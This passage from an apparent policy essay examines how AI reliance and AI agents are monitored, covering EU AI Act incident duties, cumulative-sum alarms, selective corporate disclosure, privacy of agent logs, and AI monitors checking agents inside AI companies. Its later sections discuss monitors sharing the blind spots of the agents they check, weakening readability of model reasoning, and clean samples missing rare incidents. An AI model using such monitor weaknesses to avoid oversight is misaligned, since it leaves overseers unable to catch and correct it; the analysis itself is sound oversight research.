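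However, these duties apply only once a model or system falls into a covered category, so a threshold still decides who has to monitor. The high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but doesn't mention deciding claims, so the insurer could hand over 20,000 claims a month and might never have to monitor them under these rules. Six months of logs is also too short to show a change that takes three years, unless the company keeps monthly totals as well.

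The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property. Incident reports therefore come after the harm, as do the crash reports that US carmakers file. Evidence gathered under the Act's broader duty could show earlier signs, but the law doesn't name a measure of reliance, and a company could reasonably think it had complied without one.

### From an alarm to a decision

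Nobody has to act on a measurement unless someone has decided in advance what the response will be. OpenAI published the rise from 23% to 46%, but no particular response was required. The cumulative sum test has the same limitation, since h is only a threshold on a running score. Anthropic was late to detect that its own research had accelerated, which shows that a company can have several informative measures and still spend months deciding what they mean.

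So monitoring can't replace thresholds altogether, but it changes which quantity triggers a response and how early the response comes. An early alarm will often be false or harmless, so it makes sense to start with a response that costs little. If the sum exceeded 5, for instance, the insurer could stop handing over new kinds of claims for a month and recheck a larger sample of old ones. It would take back claims only if the sample confirmed the problem. A company is much more likely to keep a promise like this than one to shut down a profitable system because of a single graph.

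OpenAI has said that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track how close they are to AI that improves itself. That would stop a company from ending a series of measurements when the results became embarrassing, but it wouldn't set a level that would trigger action.

### Who chooses the figures

Companies hold almost all of the data and have reasons to keep it private. When Anthropic redacted evidence from the assessment of its research pace, METR could say that important evidence was missing and describe some of it in a table. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

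A company can also mislead people while publishing everything it promised to. If it tracks 30 measures and chooses five to release each year, it can pick the flattering ones. Fixing the list in advance would prevent much of this.

For the more sensitive measures, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps with only combined figures for the industry made public. This would protect trade secrets, but an average can hide the company that most needs attention. If four companies catch 95% of planted errors and a fifth catches 45%, the industry average is still 85%. The government would need each company's figures and staff who could tell when a number looked wrong.

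### Privacy and AI monitors

Monitoring AI agents means recording a lot about people. The time-tracking software that Chan and colleagues discuss might use AI to classify whatever is on a researcher's screen. An agent's log includes the instructions a person typed, and an insurer's logs would contain medical records. Employees might avoid asking an agent an awkward but sensible question if they thought a manager would read it.

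Many useful measures don't need this much detail. The share of planted errors that a department of 50 people catches reveals little about any one of them, and rechecking 400 files out of 20,000 exposes 2% of customers' records. It also seems reasonable to watch agents more closely than employees. But investigating an incident usually requires the full logs, so there is a trade-off with privacy, and companies should probably restrict who can open them.

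Having an AI system read the logs protects privacy to some extent, and it may also be the only practical option. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic would need about 77 years of full-time work.

But this delegates the checking as well as the work. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, AI monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies. Monitors built this way may share the blind spots of the agents they check. There is also some evidence that monitoring is getting harder. In pre-release tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). METR's reassuring conclusion from the spring depended partly on one of these properties,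 the readability of models' reasoning.

People can still check the monitor by reading a random sample of the transcripts it cleared. Reading 1,000 transcripts at a minute each takes about 17 hours. If none of them contains a problem, the true rate of missed problems is probably below 0.3%. That rate would be excellent for late refunds, but 0.3% of 9.2 million transcripts is more than 27,000, so a clean sample can't rule out a rare and serious incident. Staged tests are a better way to check whether the monitor would catch one, because the testers know exactly what it should have caught.

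### Reliance outside the AI companies

Nearly all of this effort is about what happens inside a few AI companies. Nobody seems to be measuring how much the rest of society relies on AI, meaning how many claims, diagnoses or benefit decisions go through without a person's review, and whether anyone could take the work back. Existing figures mostly measure use. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools every day, and a statement from Google's parent company that AI generates half of Google's new code. Neither figure measures how much of that code a person understood before it went into use.

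National statistics offices could use the business surveys they already run to ask how many decisions of a given type a company makes without human review, and when its staff last did the work without the AI system. Many companies wouldn't know, and some would guess in their own favour. A smaller panel of companies that agreed to planted errors and occasional days without AI would give better data, but would cost much more per company.

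The frequency of readings matters as well as their quality. The cumulative sum test would need about ten readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation in the measure. That would take about ten years with an annual survey and two and a half with a quarterly one, not counting the time needed to establish a baseline.
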